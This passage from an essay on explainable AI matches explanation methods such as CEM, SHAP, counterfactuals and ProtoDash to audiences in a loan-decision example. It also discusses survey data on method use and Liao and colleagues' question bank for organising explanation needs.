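| Refused applicant | To know why, and what to change | Local, post-hoc, features | CEM |
| Bank executive | To know whether the model generally relies on sensible factors | Global, post-hoc, surrogate | ProfWeight |

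The contrastive explanations method (CEM) looks for the minimum an input needs to keep the same decision, and for what must be absent from it. For example, applicant A would still get the loan with an income of 0.8 and no savings. Applicant B is refused, but would not be with another 0.3 of income or savings.

There are alternatives for two of the three. If past loan officers wrote down their reasons, a method called TED can learn to produce explanations in the same terms. For the executive, the bank could train a short set of rules on the model's predictions.

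The tree has no question about who the explanation is for. The officer and the applicant follow the same path until the last step, and someone must already know that the officer needs examples and the applicant needs features. Arya and colleagues say that a data scientist would usually make these choices on the person's behalf. The tree organises the options well, but the data scientist still has to work out what B wants.

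The last step for B is also too coarse, because it mixes methods that score B's figures with methods that show B what to change. Arya and colleagues group LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals with CEM because all of them explain one output through its features.

Arya and colleagues organized the toolkit's code around the stages of building a model, rather than following the tree, because its main users are data scientists and developers.

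The three matches come from an imagined scenario, not a test with officers, applicants or executives. In a later paper by the same group, some of the methods did well in real projects. Experts at a large company judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of mistakes by a model that sorted customer complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. These ratings are evidence that the explanations seemed plausible, and they come from experts rather than customers.

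The same group's entry in the FICO credit competition provides better evidence for intrinsic models. It consisted of two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best models. Data scientists who knew the field received explanations of the competing models and tried to predict the models' outputs. The organisers scored each entry mainly on the accuracy of these predictions and partly on their speed. The two rules came first, although FICO didn't disclose the scores. The result supports short rules for expert readers under time pressure, but it doesn't show how well an applicant would understand them.

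### Method properties and what researchers use

Calderon and Reichart connect the properties of methods to the people who might need them. They expect doctors and customers, who care about individual cases, to want local explanations, and scientists and business leaders to want global ones. They think regulators would prefer model-agnostic methods, which let them check any model against the same standard. For people reading explanations of long texts, they recommend scoring a few concepts instead of every word. Dhar and colleagues similarly match global methods to developers and auditors, and local ones to professionals who use a system and to people affected by it.

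These are sensible starting points, but they don't work well when people have more than one purpose. Calderon and Reichart point out that a developer may want a local explanation to investigate an unusual error and a global one to improve part of the model. Speith mentions a scope between the two, the cohort, which would suit a question about part-time applicants as a group.

Calderon and Reichart also recorded the properties of the methods in the roughly 2,000 papers they reviewed. The table shows the share of papers that used local explanations and the share that used model-agnostic methods.

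| Field | Local | Model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 57.3% | 15.4% |
| All fields outside it and computer science | 61.7% | 19.9% |
| Healthcare | 66.5% | 23.3% |
| Neuroscience | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Social sciences | 57.7% | 23.1% |

Healthcare and neuroscience fit Calderon and Reichart's expectations, but social science fits less well. Calderon and Reichart say that social scientists prefer global explanations, but most social science papers used local ones, in almost the same proportion as in language technology.

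The count shows what researchers used, which may not be what their readers needed. LIME and SHAP accounted for 17.5% of recent papers outside language technology that didn't use large language models, compared with 6.3% of such papers within the field. Calderon and Reichart attribute much of the two methods' popularity to convenient, well-documented software. Among recent papers outside the field that did use large language models, 48.7% relied on explanations in ordinary language. Convenience may also be the reason here, since a researcher can get such an explanation by asking the model. This rapid adoption concerns Calderon and Reichart because the explanations may be unfaithful.

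### Matching methods to the four audiences

The next table combines these proposals with the evidence on each family of methods. Decision-makers have two rows because a loan officer and an executive need different things.

| Audience | Typical question | Suitable methods | Main way they mislead this audience | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model make this mistake? | Attribution, concepts, circuits, influence functions | Developers trust or misread a technical chart | Case studies in which developers found real faults; one study in which data scientists misused SHAP charts |
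| Decision-maker: loan officer or doctor | Should I follow this output? | Similar cases, marks on an image | The explanation doesn't alert them to bad advice | Mixed experiments for marks; **argument alone** for showing loan officers similar cases |
| Decision-maker: executive | Does the model generally rely on sensible factors? | Surrogates, short rules | A surrogate that works for today's customers fails for new ones | **Argument alone** |
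| Affected person | What would have changed the decision? | Counterfactuals in plain language | A true statement leaves out other options or an unfair factor | **Argument alone** |
| Auditor | Does the model treat some groups differently? | Running the model on pairs of cases that differ in one respect | A clean result on a few tests looks like proof of fairness | Researchers have found bias this way; **argument alone** that it suits auditors better than other methods |

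The evidence is best for developers and doctors, partly because researchers can recruit them more easily than refused applicants. It mostly shows that a method can help one audience, without showing that it helps that audience more than another. Even the x-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues didn't settle that comparison.

The case for counterfactuals is still strong without an experiment. B wants to know what would change the decision, and a counterfactual gives that information. The EU Court of Justice's ruling on credit checks also gives some support for using them. But neither is evidence that B would understand the letter or avoid being misled by what it leaves out.

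### Audience or question first?

Audience would make a poor first division in a taxonomy, because the same method would appear in nearly every branch. Developers use SHAP to look for faults, a bank could use it to choose the reasons in a refusal letter, and XstrAI uses it to write for both clinicians and patients. Counterfactuals can also serve different audiences. The ones that changed law students' race, for example, would be more useful to an auditor than to the students.

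One audience can also ask several questions. In the later paper on AIX360, a team that checked models at a large financial institution had four:

| The team's question | Methods in AIX360 |
|---|---|
| Which features matter most in general? | Two rule-based models, ProfWeight |
| Which features led to this decision? | LIME, SHAP |
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | CEM and a version of CEM for images |
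| Do similar inputs get the same decision? | ProtoDash |

Sorting by question separates SHAP from CEM, which the decision tree had grouped together. Each of the eight methods also appears only once, but this is less impressive than it looks because Arya and colleagues say the toolkit inspired some of the questions. ProtoDash can also choose examples that summarise a whole dataset, a use that none of the team's questions covers.

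Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, developed a much fuller list, which they call a question bank. They discussed it with 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), it has nine main categories, plus one for other questions. In the loan case, they might look like this:

| Category | Example | What could answer it |
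|---|---|---|
| Input | Which past loans did the model learn from? | Documentation |
| Output | What does a score of 0.5 mean? | Documentation |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Test results |
| How | How does it score applicants in general? | A short set of rules or a surrogate |
| Why | Why did B score 0.5? | An attribution |
| Why not | Why didn't B get approval? | A comparison with the threshold |
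| What if | What if B had savings of 0.4? | Running the model, which gives 0.7 and a refusal |
| How to be that | What would get B an approval? | A counterfactual: 0.3 more |
| How to still be this | How much could A lose and keep the approval? | A safe range: up to 0.7 in total |

Three of the nine don't need an explanation method, which a taxonomy of methods wouldn't show. The last two are especially relevant to applicants, but *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes them as less widely used.

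Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the idea into a procedure. Designers find out what users ask, choose techniques that can answer those questions, and then use the same questions to evaluate the design. The paper demonstrates the procedure on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) similarly matches questions to methods, but presents the matches only as a suggestion and covers only methods in current open-source toolkits, so its guide needs revising as the software changes.

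This approach also has philosophical support. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) uses Peter Achinstein's theory of explanation to argue that something is explainable when the information in it can adequately answer certain basic questions. Van Fraassen's account gives similar support, but it also shows a weakness in the question bank, because "why?" alone doesn't specify the contrast or the kind of reason wanted.

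The question bank may also leave out questions that matter to affected people. Liao and colleagues based it partly on what existing algorithms could answer, and the designers they interviewed were reporting other people's needs. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* reports a later survey of 20 users of a bird-identification app, but they had much less at stake than someone refused a loan.

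It still works better to sort methods by question first and by audience second. The question narrows the choice of method, and the audience determines the wording, the acceptable error and which results to include. If B asks what would lead to an approval, the bank should leave out changes B can't make, but it should include them when an auditor asks the same question about B's case, because a counterfactual that changes B's religion may be the most important result.

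But the bank can't rely on people to ask every question that matters to them. An applicant who doesn't suspect religious bias won't ask about it, and a letter that answers only the applicant's question won't reveal it. A list of audiences helps the bank remember to consider what an auditor would ask about the same decision.
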